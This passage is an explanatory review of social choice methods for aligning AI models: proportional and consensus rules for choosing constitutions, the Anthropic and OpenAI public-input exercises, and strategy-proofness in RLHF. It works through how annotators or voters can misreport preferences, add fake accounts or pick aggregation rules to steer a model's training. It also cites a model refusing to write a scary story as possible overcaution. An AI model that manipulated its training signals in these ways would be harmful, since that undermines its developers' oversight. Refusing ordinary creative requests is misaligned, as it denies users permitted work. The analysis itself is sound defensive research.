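After five rounds, the 60 have won three times and the 40 twice, in exact proportion to their numbers. Simple proportionality requires this result when preferences never change and each person approves one option. *Perpetual Voting* (2021) discusses two further axioms, one of which limits how long anyone can go without a satisfying result. The other requires that unanimous decisions not affect later ones, which holds here because weights don't change when nobody loses.

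Random choice can meet the first of these only on average. A group with a 10% chance of winning each decision still has a 12% chance of losing 20 in a row.

Real preferences change from one question to the next, and so do the groups. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) therefore tracks agreement across rounds and lets voters rank options instead of only approving them. A chatbot's developer would also need a record of who lost each decision. Keeping one is easiest when software models vote on people's behalf, since the system can store every vote. But a count of wins treats all decisions as equally important, and winning ten decisions about tone doesn't make up for losing one about medical advice.

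### When one consistent answer is fairer

Suppose 10% of voters want a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent. Under exact proportionality, it would answer one in ten such requests at random. Anyone who asked 20 times would then have an 88% chance of getting the instructions at least once, so the 10% would in effect have decided the question for everyone. Letting groups take turns deciding would have the same result, so a safety rule has to apply every time.

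Varied answers are also wrong when a question has a correct answer. If 10% of people are mistaken about the safe dose of a medicine, no patient should get their answer. In decisions about individuals, random variation treats similar people differently. If an employer screened each job applicant by the standards of a randomly chosen voter, it might reject one applicant and interview another with the same qualifications.

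Even on questions of value, a compromise can be better than a lottery. In Stray and colleagues' study, each side's approval would have averaged about 0.61 if a coin toss had decided between the two one-sided responses, while the balanced response scored 0.68 with one side and 0.69 with the other. Yet exact proportionality would never select the balanced response if everyone ranked it second, because the axiom counts only first choices.

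Random variation is most useful in creative work, such as stories and images, where Halpern and colleagues recommend it to keep a model from repeating a few popular outputs. For highly contested or sensitive issues, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer, but they warn that frequent refusals make a system less useful and that an apparently neutral answer can still favour one side.

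When one rule must apply to everyone, groups can still have a fair share of influence over that rule. For example, a list of written principles can include some from each large group, and axioms of justified representation specify what each group is entitled to.

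## Choosing a model's written principles with public input

Choosing a constitution for an AI system resembles electing a committee, in that voters approve as many principles as they like and a fixed number go into the text. Halpern and colleagues point out that someone must still decide what happens when two of these principles conflict.

Suppose 100 people vote to choose five principles for a chatbot. Sixty approve principles a, b, c, d and e, and the other 40 approve f, g and h. If the five principles with the most approvals win, the constitution consists of a to e, and 40 people approve nothing in it.

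### What a group can claim

An axiom called justified representation forbids this result. When n voters fill k places, the axiom requires that if at least n/k voters all approve the same principle, at least one of them approves something in the final text. Here n/k is 20. The 40 voters all approve f, but none of them approves anything in the final text, so choosing the five most approved principles violates the axiom.

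Justified representation is a weak requirement. Replacing e with f would satisfy it, although 40% of the voters would then have only one principle in five. A stronger form, extended justified representation, takes account of a group's size. If at least ℓ × n/k voters all approve the same ℓ principles, at least one of those voters must approve ℓ or more of the winners. The 40 voters are twice the number needed for one place and agree on three principles, so they can claim two places, and the other 60 can claim three. Every constitution that meets both claims has three principles from a to e and two from f to h.

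Proportional justified representation lies between these two and counts every winner that anyone in the group approves. Suppose 20 of the 40 also approve a principle p, and the other 20 also approve q. The constitution a, b, c, p, q passes this test because the group's members approve two winners between them, p and q. It fails the extended version because no member approves more than one winner, although all 40 could have had two from f, g and h.

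A rule called the method of equal shares satisfies all three axioms. In the example, each voter gets 1 unit of money and each principle costs 20. A principle's supporters split its price equally, and the rule repeatedly selects the principle that costs each supporter least. The 60 pay a third of a unit each for a, then for b and c. They can't fill the remaining places because they have spent all their money and can't spend the minority's. The 40 pay half a unit each for f and then for g.

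These axioms protect a group's distinctive views only when there are too few shared principles to fill the constitution. If all 100 people also approved five other principles, such as "be honest", a constitution of those five would satisfy even the extended version, yet it would address nothing that divides the 60 from the 40.

### How Collective Constitutional AI chose its principles

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to write and vote on rules for a chatbot, and then trained a model on the result. CIP chose constitutional AI because its written principles make it easier for the public to understand and oversee than earlier training methods. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

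The participants matched the US adult population in age, gender, income and region. They also had to have read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. At the time, 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter excluded a large part of the public. The paper reports 1,002 participants, although its two opinion groups add up to 1,094.

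The researchers wrote 21 "seed statements". Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements, and after 30 votes they could add their own, which produced 1,127 more. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275. For example, they removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, on the grounds that the model had no means of reporting anything. That was a sensible judgement about a chatbot in 2023, but it also stopped participants from voting on a real question of values.

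At least nine of the 21 seed statements reappear among the final 75 principles, either alone or merged with others, and five of those nine came from the constitution that Anthropic was already using. This gives some reason to doubt Huang and colleagues' view that so few seed statements were unlikely to make a material difference. Voters didn't favour the seed statements unduly, since almost half of all statements passed, and participants might have written similar ones themselves. But the organisers supplied some or all of the wording behind about an eighth of the public constitution.

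To combine the votes, the researchers used Polis, an online platform that sorts participants into groups with similar voting patterns. It found two groups, of 708 and 386 people. Each statement s then received a score for group-aware consensus, or GAC:

GAC(s) = share of group A that agrees with s × share of group B that agrees with s

A statement scores 1 if everyone agrees with it and 0 if nobody in one of the groups does. The researchers took statements in order from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723. The table applies this cut-off to four invented statements.

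| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | All participants agree | GAC | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
| Second | 100% | 70% | 89% | 0.70 | No |
| Third | 76% | 98% | 84% | 0.74 | Yes |
| Fourth | 80% | 30% | 62% | 0.24 | No |

The second statement loses despite having the most support overall, because almost a third of the smaller group doesn't agree with it. Passing counts against a statement as much as disagreeing does, so an unfamiliar idea can fail without anyone objecting to it.

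Chance probably decided whether some statements were selected. Participants cast 34 votes each on average, so a typical person saw about an eighth of the 275 statements. The 38,252 votes come to about 139 per statement, of which perhaps 49 came from the smaller group. With 49 votes, an agreement rate of 80% has a standard error of about six percentage points. The cut-off was also very close to the median score of 0.70, so a small error could easily move a statement across it.

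Three people then merged similar statements by hand and resolved disagreements by discussion. This is a manual form of clone robustness. It matters for training as well as for the count, because an idea that appears in several principles influences more of the model's training. Merging reduced this effect but didn't remove it. Twelve statements about reliability and honesty became eight principles, and people could disagree about whether these are distinct ideas or repeat a single idea and give it eight times the weight.

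Finally, the researchers reworded each statement as an instruction for comparing responses. "AI should never control humans" became part of an instruction to choose the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans", which replaced the ban that voters had approved with a preference.

### Testing the consensus formula

The formula satisfies a version of unanimity. When everyone has voted on two statements, and everyone who agrees with the first also agrees with the second, the second can't score lower. The formula also treats people within a group alike. But it gives every group equal weight whatever its size, so one vote in the group of 386 changes a score more than one vote in the group of 708.

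Monotonicity holds if the groups stay fixed, because an extra "agree" can only raise a statement's score. However, Polis computes the groups from the same votes. One changed vote can shift the boundary between groups and move other people across it, which may lower the agreement rate in one group. The simple proof therefore fails for the whole procedure.

The formula doesn't guarantee justified representation either. If 14% of each group rejected every winning statement and all agreed on something else, the winners could still have 86% support in both groups and a GAC of 0.74. With 95 places and 1,094 voters, 12 people who agree are enough to claim a place, yet this minority of about 150 would get none, because the formula protects only the groups that the Polis software finds.

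Such an extreme minority probably didn't exist. Every winning statement had the support of at least 72% of each opinion group, so an average member of the smaller group agreed with at least 72% of the winners. That group made up 35% of the participants, so extended justified representation would entitle it to at most 35% of the places. It did very well by this measure because the two groups agreed on so much.

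*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is "a kind of rule by the majority", in which principles chosen by most participants govern everyone. This is only partly right, because a majority can't impose a principle that many members of the other opinion group reject. Between those two groups, the formula works more like a veto. The objection is stronger for minorities spread across both groups, such as the 14% above.

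The voters ended up with no say on the questions that divided them. One statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the groups to be included in the constitution, so the model's other training determines how it handles the conflict.

### From the vote to the model

Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one written with public input and one standard. About half of the concepts in the two texts overlapped. The models did equally well in tests of mathematics and language, but the model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Disability was among the categories with the largest differences, and the public constitution has a principle about accessibility that the standard one lacks.

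These results show that the constitution affected the model's behaviour, but not that the model followed what people had voted for. Huang and colleagues didn't measure that directly, and *C3AI* (2025) reported that how closely such models follow a given principle had still not been investigated. In one example, the public model refused to write a very scary story about death, while the standard model wrote one. Under the public constitution, the model should choose the "least scary" response. But people who agreed that a chatbot shouldn't be scary may not have meant that it should refuse requests for horror stories.

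The public model's answers to political survey questions were also slightly less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the public's preference for impartiality. A model can follow people's rules for a chatbot without sharing their opinions, so comparing its opinions with theirs is a poor test of whether it follows their rules.

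The experiment produced a research model, and Anthropic had no obligation to adopt the public's text. In the 2024 model card for Claude 3, the company reported adding one of the 75 principles from the vote, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. The vote therefore affected a widely used product, but only slightly.

### OpenAI's collective alignment exercise

OpenAI's counterpart to a constitution is its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people as preparation for much broader public input. In August 2025, the company published the results of a fuller exercise in *Collective alignment*.

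About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. OpenAI selected prompts on which people might reasonably disagree and produced four responses to each, three of them written to reflect different opinions. Each participant ranked the responses to between five and 20 prompts and explained their choices, but didn't vote on principles.

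To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a language model rank the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The largest disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support for the Spec than it looks. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model, which had already been trained on human preference data, may have predicted what people like instead of applying the Spec's text. A high average can also include a dissatisfied minority. If 75 people in 100 agreed with the rankings 90% of the time and the other 25 only 50% of the time, the average would still be 80%.

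OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. In the other, a model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher caught things the automated method missed, such as a wish for the chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, but no researcher could read a million people's answers this way.

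Company staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, product plans and risks that participants hadn't considered, such as mass political manipulation. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views.

We can't test this process for monotonicity or participation, because no fixed rule connects the rankings with the changes. The same rankings might have led a different researcher or review meeting to a different text. The process doesn't guarantee unanimity, since the company could reject a change that every participant wanted. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes to the rules that rank highest in the Spec, so the public has the least influence over the rules that override all others.

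At this stage, OpenAI looked for preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. It did not aim for proportionality. Both companies looked for consensus, but Anthropic's exercise used a published formula and open data, so outsiders can recalculate the result and dispute it.

It is unclear whether public input shaped the next major revision, in October 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* had said that the company was investing in mechanisms such as collective alignment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the October revision to the growing abilities of its models, which need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company says that it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries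 within which developers and users direct the models.

Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old one, found that the strictest prohibitions hadn't changed, and criticised the removal of instructions to love humanity and be curious. Some participants in the 2025 exercise might also have objected to the removal, or approved of it, but they had ranked answers, not passages of the Spec. To show that the public had influenced a revision, OpenAI would have to link particular changes to particular results, as it set out to do in 2025.

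### Guarantees when nobody reads the whole list

Justified representation is hard to check when each person sees only some of the statements, as in Anthropic's exercise. In the earlier example of 100 people, we might know only that 60 approve each of principles a to e and 40 approve each of f to h. Two very different populations fit these totals.

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
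| Approve a to e only | 60 people | 20 people |
| Approve f to h only | 40 people | None |
| Approve a to h | None | 40 people |
| Approve nothing | None | 40 people |
| Does choosing a to e satisfy justified representation? | No | Yes |

In the second population, everyone who approves f, g and h also approves a to e. To tell the two populations apart, we need people who have voted on principles from both sets. The problem quickly gets worse as lists get longer. If participants each see 34 of 275 statements at random, only about one in 400,000 will have seen any particular six, so almost nobody could tell us directly whether they like a sixth statement but none of five winners.

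Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2023) study this problem in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*. They prove that methods which decide in advance which statements each person will see need an impractical amount of information. They instead choose statements as the votes come in, so that later participants vote on those that look promising from earlier votes. This can provably achieve standard forms of fair representation even if each person votes on only a small fraction of the statements.

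The method requires more trust in the software, because the software now decides which statements are shown to more participants. Unless the first participants are a fair sample, a principle that does badly with them may never reach the people who would have supported it. The guarantee also covers only statements on the list, so it can't help a group whose principle a moderator deleted.

### Letting a model write the options

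*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2024) goes further by treating every statement that anyone could write as an option. Participants first describe their opinions in their own words. A language model then predicts how highly each person would rate a given statement and writes new statements that a group of a certain size would rate highly.

With 100 people and five places, the model first writes the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. The 20 people who rate it highest are assigned to it and leave the process. The model then writes a second statement for the remaining 80, and so on until everyone has been assigned to a statement.

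This satisfies an axiom called balanced justified representation, which rules out any case where 20 people would all rate some other statement at least θ while each rates their own statement below θ. Suppose there were such a group, and consider the first round in which one of its members left. All 20 were still present when that round began, so the model could have written the statement they prefer, and its 20th highest rating would have been at least θ. The 20th highest rating of the statement it actually wrote must have been at least as high. So everyone who left in that round, including the member of the group, rates their statement at θ or more, which contradicts the assumption.

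The researchers tried the method in a pilot on how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. Of 100 participants, 93 said the five statements represented them "mostly" or "perfectly". This is a very good result for only five statements, but it measures satisfaction, not whether the statements meet the axiom. Five vague statements that nobody could object to might also have scored well. To confirm that the axiom holds, we would have to show that no group of 20 would prefer some other statement.

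The proof assumes that the language model always finds the best statement and predicts ratings perfectly, which no real model does. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia prove guarantees that allow for errors in both tasks. They also replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. If 100 people share 500 words, for example, a group of 20 can claim a statement of up to 100 words. They test the method with GPT-4o on opinions about improving a city and on reviews of medicines.

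A generative method removes the need for seed statements, but it gives control over the list to the language model and to whoever writes its instructions. If the model is bad at predicting what a small community thinks, it will write worse statements for that community, and its own predictions won't reveal the problem. Participants should therefore rate the final statements, as they did in the pilot.

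### Consensus or proportional shares

In the opening example, a proportional rule gives the 40 two principles, while group-aware consensus gives all eight principles a score of zero because one side or the other rejects each of them. Supporters of consensus would consider the zeros correct, because a constitution governs what a model does for everyone, including people who reject one of its principles. Huang and colleagues argue that broad agreement makes a group less likely to reject the result, which they consider crucial for legitimacy.

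Consensus favors vague principles, however, because people agree on those most easily. Under the public constitution, the model should choose the response that has "the most good qualities", that is "most worthwhile" and that is "most acceptable". Hardly anyone could vote against these principles, but they give a model very little guidance. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a general principle but disagree about how to apply it. Whoever trains the model then settles the disagreement, and the voters don't see how.

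A proportional constitution would include such disagreements in the text, but it might not give each side a fair share of influence over the model's behaviour. Suppose three of the five principles favour one answer to a question and two favour another. In the original form of constitutional AI, a model judges each pair of responses by a principle drawn at random, so the first answer wins 60% of the comparisons. Training with β = 10 would then raise that answer's probability from 50% to 98%, leaving the minority with almost no effect on the model's answer despite having two-fifths of the text.

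Proportional rules can also select principles that contradict each other, such as the two about liberty and the common good. Contradictions are tolerable between considerations that a model should weigh, but not between safety rules, which must always apply. Consensus is therefore easiest to justify for firm prohibitions, and proportionality for priorities, where a model can take several views into account.

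A developer could also offer several constitutions. OpenAI suggests that future work could define multiple defaults, each reflecting a different set of values. Generative social choice works well for this because it already assigns each person to one statement. For 100 people, five defaults would mean five different chatbots, each designed for 20 of them. But this approach, like anything left to users, suits only choices that affect nobody else, such as tone or how readily the chatbot gives its own opinion.

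## Strategy-proofness and other ways to manipulate the result

All the methods described so far treat people's stated preferences as their real ones. This is risky because, under most voting rules, people can sometimes get a better result by lying.

A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences. Let Pᵢ be what voter i really wants and P′ᵢ anything else they might report. Then, whatever the other voters say,

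f(X, P₁, …, Pᵢ, …, Pₙ) ≿ᵢ f(X, P₁, …, P′ᵢ, …, Pₙ)

Voters under such a rule don't have to guess how others will vote, because honesty is always at least as good as any lie. An approximate form of the axiom allows a small gain from lying. If a voter's best outcome is worth 1 and their worst is worth 0, a rule with a tolerance of 0.01 lets nobody gain more than 0.01 this way. Researchers who design rules by machine learning call the largest available gain "regret" and estimate it by searching for the best lie. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that a weak search can miss that lie, which makes a rule look harder to manipulate than it is.

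The Borda count is not strategy-proof. Suppose 60 people rank A over B over C, and 40 rank B over A over C. If everyone votes honestly, A wins by 160 points to 140. But if the 40 claim to rank B over C over A, B wins by 140 to 120. Only 21 of them need to lie for B to win outright, since 20 false ballots produce a tie at 140.

Halpern and colleagues showed that reward learning ranks responses as the Borda count does, so the same lie works in RLHF. The 40 only have to mark C as better than A whenever they see that pair. If a model starts by giving the three answers equally often and β is 10, this raises B's probability from about 2% to about 95%. Annotators can gain by choosing the answer they like less, even though each comparison has only two options, because a vote for C against A also lowers A's score relative to B.

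If the 60 retaliate by ranking A over C over B, A wins again with 120 points, C gets 100 and B gets 80. The reward model would then score C above B, even though everyone really ranks C last.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that switching to another voting rule can't solve this problem in general. Their theorem covers rules that accept every possible set of rankings, pick one winner without using chance, and can produce at least three different winners. Any such rule that is strategy-proof is a dictatorship.

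The theorem therefore excludes every rule of this kind that satisfies anonymity. It doesn't exclude a system that ignores everyone, because that system has only one possible result. It also doesn't exclude majority rule between two options, where voting for the option you like less can never help you, so a yes/no vote on whether to allow an AI system is strategy-proof.

Drawing one ballot at random and following it is also strategy-proof, because a voter can only lose by naming something other than their favourite. But chance doesn't help much beyond that. Gibbard later showed that every strategy-proof random rule is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on a single voter or only chooses between two fixed options.

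The theorem shows that in some profile one voter can gain by lying, but not how often this happens. The voter also has to recognise the opportunity. In the example, the 40 had to know that A was ahead of B and that C was too weak to win.

### One number and the median

Strategy-proofness is much easier to achieve when people vote on a single number and have single-peaked preferences, meaning each voter has an ideal value and likes other values less the further they are from it in either direction. The theorem doesn't apply because these voters can't hold every possible ranking. For example, someone whose ideal error rate is 1% can't prefer 10% to 5%.

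Suppose five people choose the maximum error rate for a hiring tool, and they want 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 10%. If the rule takes the mean, the result is 4.2%, but the person who wants 10% can raise it to exactly 10% by asking for 39%. If the rule takes the median, the result is 3%, and it stays there if that person reports any number above 3%. Reporting a number below 3% would only lower it.

Groups can't manipulate the median to their advantage either. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, trace this result to the economist Hervé Moulin. The people who want 5% and 10% can't raise the median above 3% by working together, because both their answers are already higher than that. They would need help from one of the other three, and a higher median would leave all three worse off.

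This protection has very little downside. The five wishes lie a total of 12 percentage points from the median and 13.2 from the mean, and no other number gives a lower total than the median. If people's dissatisfaction grows in proportion to the distance from their ideal, the strategy-proof choice is therefore also the best one for total welfare. The method still works if people with more at stake get extra weight, as long as nobody can change their weight by changing their report.

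Some preferences about thresholds are not single-peaked, however. Someone might think a tool with a moderate error rate is the most dangerous, because staff will trust it without checking. That person could prefer both 1% and 10% to 5%, and might then gain by lying about their preferences.

### What one annotator can do to RLHF

A chatbot's behaviour varies in many ways at once, and annotators influence it by comparing responses instead of reporting numbers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each annotator values responses by a weighted sum of known features. Annotators are given a fixed list of pairs to compare, but they can answer as if they had different weights. They care about how the trained model behaves, and the developer wants to maximise their average welfare.

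In the paper's simplest example, two annotators influence the choice between two answers. Suppose the features are detail and caution, and the annotators are Mia, who cares only about detail, and Leo, who cares only about caution.

| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Caution | 0.5 | 0 |
| Value to Mia | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value to Leo | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
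| Total if Mia claims to dislike caution | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If Mia and Leo are both honest, the model learns to give answer a. If Mia claims to dislike caution as much as she likes detail, it learns to give b, and her welfare rises from 0.5 to 0.75 while Leo's falls to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same kind of misreporting also works against a method that maximises the welfare of the worst-off annotator.

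One strategic annotator can do much more damage than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single one can make the result almost arbitrarily bad, using an example like this one. Suppose 100 people each gain 1 unit from answer a and nothing from answer b, while one more person gains nothing from a and 0.01 from b. Answer b is also very formal, which nobody cares about. If the method accepts values of up to 101, the last person can claim to value formality and report a value of 101 for b. Answer b then wins by 101 to 100, and total welfare falls from 100 to 0.01.

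In RLHF, people can exaggerate their preferences by choosing consistently. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people with weak preferences choose inconsistently, so someone who always picks the more formal response appears to feel strongly about formality. A developer could limit the effect of exaggeration by scaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, but this wouldn't make the method strategy-proof. Mia could report weights of 0.71 for detail and −0.71 for caution, and b would still win by 0.53 to 0.5.

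Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, with k annotators, any fully strategy-proof method must sometimes achieve no more than about 1/k of the highest possible welfare. For example, suppose a method always follows the preference of one particular annotator out of ten. That annotator values option a at 1 and option b at 0.99, while the other nine value a at 0 and b at 1. The method picks a, which gives a total welfare of 1, although b would give 9.99.

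Following a random annotator doesn't help if all ten have different favourites but share a second choice that each values at 0.99. The method never picks the shared option, even though it would give a total of 9.9. These are worst cases, and following any one annotator loses much less value when they mostly agree.

### The pessimistic median

To avoid this drawback, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions and accept approximate strategy-proofness. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), fits separate weights to each annotator's comparisons and finds which other weights are consistent with the data. It then takes the median weight across annotators for each feature. Because many medians are usually consistent with the data, it chooses the model whose worst result across all of them is best.

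The central assumption is that the developer can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. With perfect data, the best model then has as much of a feature as possible if its median weight is positive, and as little as possible if it is negative. In effect, the algorithm holds a separate majority vote on each feature. An annotator who likes caution already counts on the positive side, so they can't gain by exaggerating.

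With real data, errors in the estimated weights can leave annotators a small incentive to lie. The upper bound on what an annotator can gain by lying halves when each annotator makes four times as many comparisons, but only if those comparisons are varied enough to reveal the annotator's weight on every feature. The upper bound on lost welfare is harder to keep low because part of it grows with the number of annotators. With ten times as many annotators, each would have to make a hundred times as many comparisons to keep that part from growing.

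A chatbot is unlikely to meet these conditions. Annotators often judge only a few pairs each, and features depend on one another, since an answer can't get much more detailed without getting longer. Mia and Leo's case also violates the central assumption, because more detail is possible only with less caution.

The proof that the algorithm approaches the best possible model as data and annotators increase also has a gap. It treats the median weight as close to the average when there are many annotators, which is wrong for lopsided populations. If 60% of people give caution a weight of −1 and 40% give it +4, the average is +1, but the median stays at −1 however many people take part. The algorithm would then remove caution even though adding it would raise total welfare. Like an ordinary majority vote, it can therefore fail a minority with a lot at stake.

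### Paying people to be honest

Another solution is to charge people for the effects of their reports. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that trains one model for several paying groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports how much it values each response, and the company maximises the total value while keeping the model close to its original version. Without these charges, a group that places some value on every response, but not equally, can always gain by understating how much it values its least favourite.

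Sun and colleagues remove this incentive with a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, which charges each group for the loss its report causes everyone else. Mia's lie causes Leo a loss of 0.5, so she has to pay 0.5 for an answer worth 0.75 to her, which leaves her with 0.25. If she is honest, she pays nothing and keeps 0.5.

But the same rule charges Leo 0.25 when he reports honestly, because without his report answer b would win and Mia would have 0.75 instead of 0.5. A hospital may accept such a charge as part of the price of a service, but citizens would be paying a fee for changing the result of a vote. The method also requires everyone to value outcomes in money. Since a given sum matters more to poor people than to rich ones, a poor person with a lot at stake might not be able to afford to report it.

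Payments suit paid annotators better, because the developer pays them anyway and can pay more for honest work. On factual questions, the developer can include some items with known answers. For subjective questions, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions schemes such as Bayesian truth serum, which bases each person's payment partly on what other people say. These schemes need careful design, because simply paying people for agreeing with each other would encourage people with minority views to report the majority's view.

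Such payments also work only if people care more about the money than about influencing the model, but citizens take part because they want influence. *Users as Annotators* (2025) adds that contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers are infeasible for ordinary anonymous users.

A developer can also reward honesty with influence. In Hao and Duan's method, workers report things like traffic conditions, and those whose reports turn out to be accurate get more weight in later rounds. Hao and Duan prove that honesty is then the best strategy. The average shortfall compared with the most accurate worker also shrinks towards zero, which the median can't achieve because it doesn't give more weight to workers who have been accurate. However, the method needs a source of truth, such as road sensors that later show whether there was a traffic jam, and there is no such source for whether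 a chatbot should put individual liberty before the common good.

### Limiting what a group can gain

An organised group can often change a result when no single voter could. Kim and colleagues, who proposed the proportional algorithm discussed earlier, also define a weaker guarantee against groups, called population-bounded manipulability. If a group makes up a share w of the voters and all its members have the same favourite, the axiom requires that

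probability of the favourite after any misreport by the group ≤ γ₁ × w + γ₂

where γ₁ is greater than 0 and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. Only a group that includes everyone can then make its favourite certain to win.

For their algorithm, both constants are ½, so a group with 40% of the voters can never get its favourite more than 70% of the time. The actual limit is often lower. In the example where 40 people lied about C, the algorithm gives B 40% of the time whether or not they lie, because A's support in its worst head-to-head contest is 60% either way.

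Neither RLHF nor maximal lotteries satisfy the axiom. Suppose three groups of about equal size favour A, B and C, and each group is evenly split on the other two options. A beats B by 51% to 49% and beats C by slightly less, so a maximal lottery always picks A. If C's supporters still rank C first but all claim to prefer B to A, they create a majority cycle, and C's probability rises from zero to about 94%.

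Kim and colleagues also used rankings of 20 films to measure how much groups could gain by misreporting. On average, a group could raise its favourite's probability by 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under NLHF, and 0.09 under the new rule with b = 1. The new rule's advantage disappears when b is large, because it then nearly always picks one option.

This guarantee is useful, but it doesn't replace strategy-proofness. It only limits how much a group can promote its favourite, so individuals can still gain by lying. For example, people whose favourite has no chance might lie to help their second choice.

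### Whether people actually lie

There is very little evidence that people misreport their preferences to steer AI systems. Hao and Duan cite two examples from other settings. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, falsely claimed to have certain experience or devices to get better-paid work. Weather forecasters have exaggerated the chance of rain, which Hao and Duan interpret as an attempt to gain influence over a combined forecast. But the workers were lying about themselves for money, and the forecasters may just have wanted to avoid blame for unexpected rain. Sun and colleagues' experiments with language models confirm that lying can benefit the liar, but they don't show that people do it.

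Most paid annotators probably have little reason to lie, since they don't know how others answered and may never use the finished model. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a problem that may well be more common than lying, which is that annotators' answers often express no genuine preference. Strategy-proofness can't fix that, because it only removes a reason to hide a preference that someone already has.

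A public vote on a disputed principle would give people much stronger reasons to lie, especially if campaign groups told their members how to vote. In Anthropic's constitution exercise, a statement needed a consensus score of at least 0.723. If everyone had voted on every statement, a tenth of the participants (about 107 people), all from the smaller opinion group, could have blocked any statement by refusing to agree with it. Some might have refused to agree with a principle they found acceptable, to leave room for one they liked more.

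Lies like these are hard to detect. In the first example, the 40 people who lie cast the same ballots as 40 people who honestly rank A last. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that manipulation is rare. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that developers largely ignore the possibility of manipulation and average the feedback they receive.

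### Manipulation without a false vote

In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) defines manipulation as any action that shifts society's combined values in a direction the manipulator prefers. People can do this by lying about their own preferences, but also by changing who counts, what voters value, or how the system combines their views. Strategy-proofness does not protect against the last three methods, because it takes the voters, their true preferences and the aggregation rule as given.

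The median vote on error rates shows how effective they can be. Every human voter in this table is honest.

| Attack | Numbers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 | 3% |
| Add four fake accounts that ask for 10% | 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10% |
| Exclude the two strictest voters | 3, 5, 10 | 5% |
| Persuade the two strictest voters to want 6% | 3, 5, 6, 6, 10 | 6% |
| Replace the median with the mean | 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 | 4.2% |

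Designers can change whose votes count by giving votes only to people likely to agree with them. Outsiders can change who votes by frightening people away or telling them the wrong voting date. If AI systems ever get a vote, someone could win by copying the software. Anonymity makes fake accounts more effective, since the rule has to give each one as much weight as a real person.

In Baum's most extreme scenario, one country builds a very powerful AI system that follows the values of everyone alive, and a rival country kills the builders' population so that the system will follow the values of the rival's people instead. The genocide of Indigenous peoples has also reduced the influence of their values under any method that counts only the living.

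Designers can also distort a survey's results by asking loaded questions or leaving out options. Others can change people's values through disinformation or forced assimilation, but also through education and honest argument. Baum's definition of manipulation includes all of these, so we need a way to tell good manipulation from bad. Baum suggests asking whether existing democratic decisions, such as laws, allow the action, whether it improves how the system counts people and their values, and whether it is right according to an independent ethical theory.

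Women's campaigns for the vote were good manipulation because they improved the choice of who counted. A system that counts only living people counts them no worse after someone kills opponents, so condemning the killing requires a law or an independent ethical theory. Baum concludes that AI ethics shouldn't rely on social choice alone. One of Baum's suggestions is to have an AI system mainly maximise people's wellbeing and follow their collective choices wherever doing so would reduce wellbeing only a little. That would limit the harm from a manipulated vote, but it would give more power to whoever defines wellbeing.

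Changing the aggregation rule can be the easiest manipulation to justify in public. Baum points out that designers can choose, from the ethically defensible rules, the one that gives the result they want. For example, when plurality and the Borda count produce different winners, a developer that has seen the ballots can choose whichever rule elects its favourite. Publishing the rule before anyone votes makes this harder, but a developer with good polling data can still predict which rule will produce the result it wants.

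## Axioms that conflict, and how the mechanisms compare

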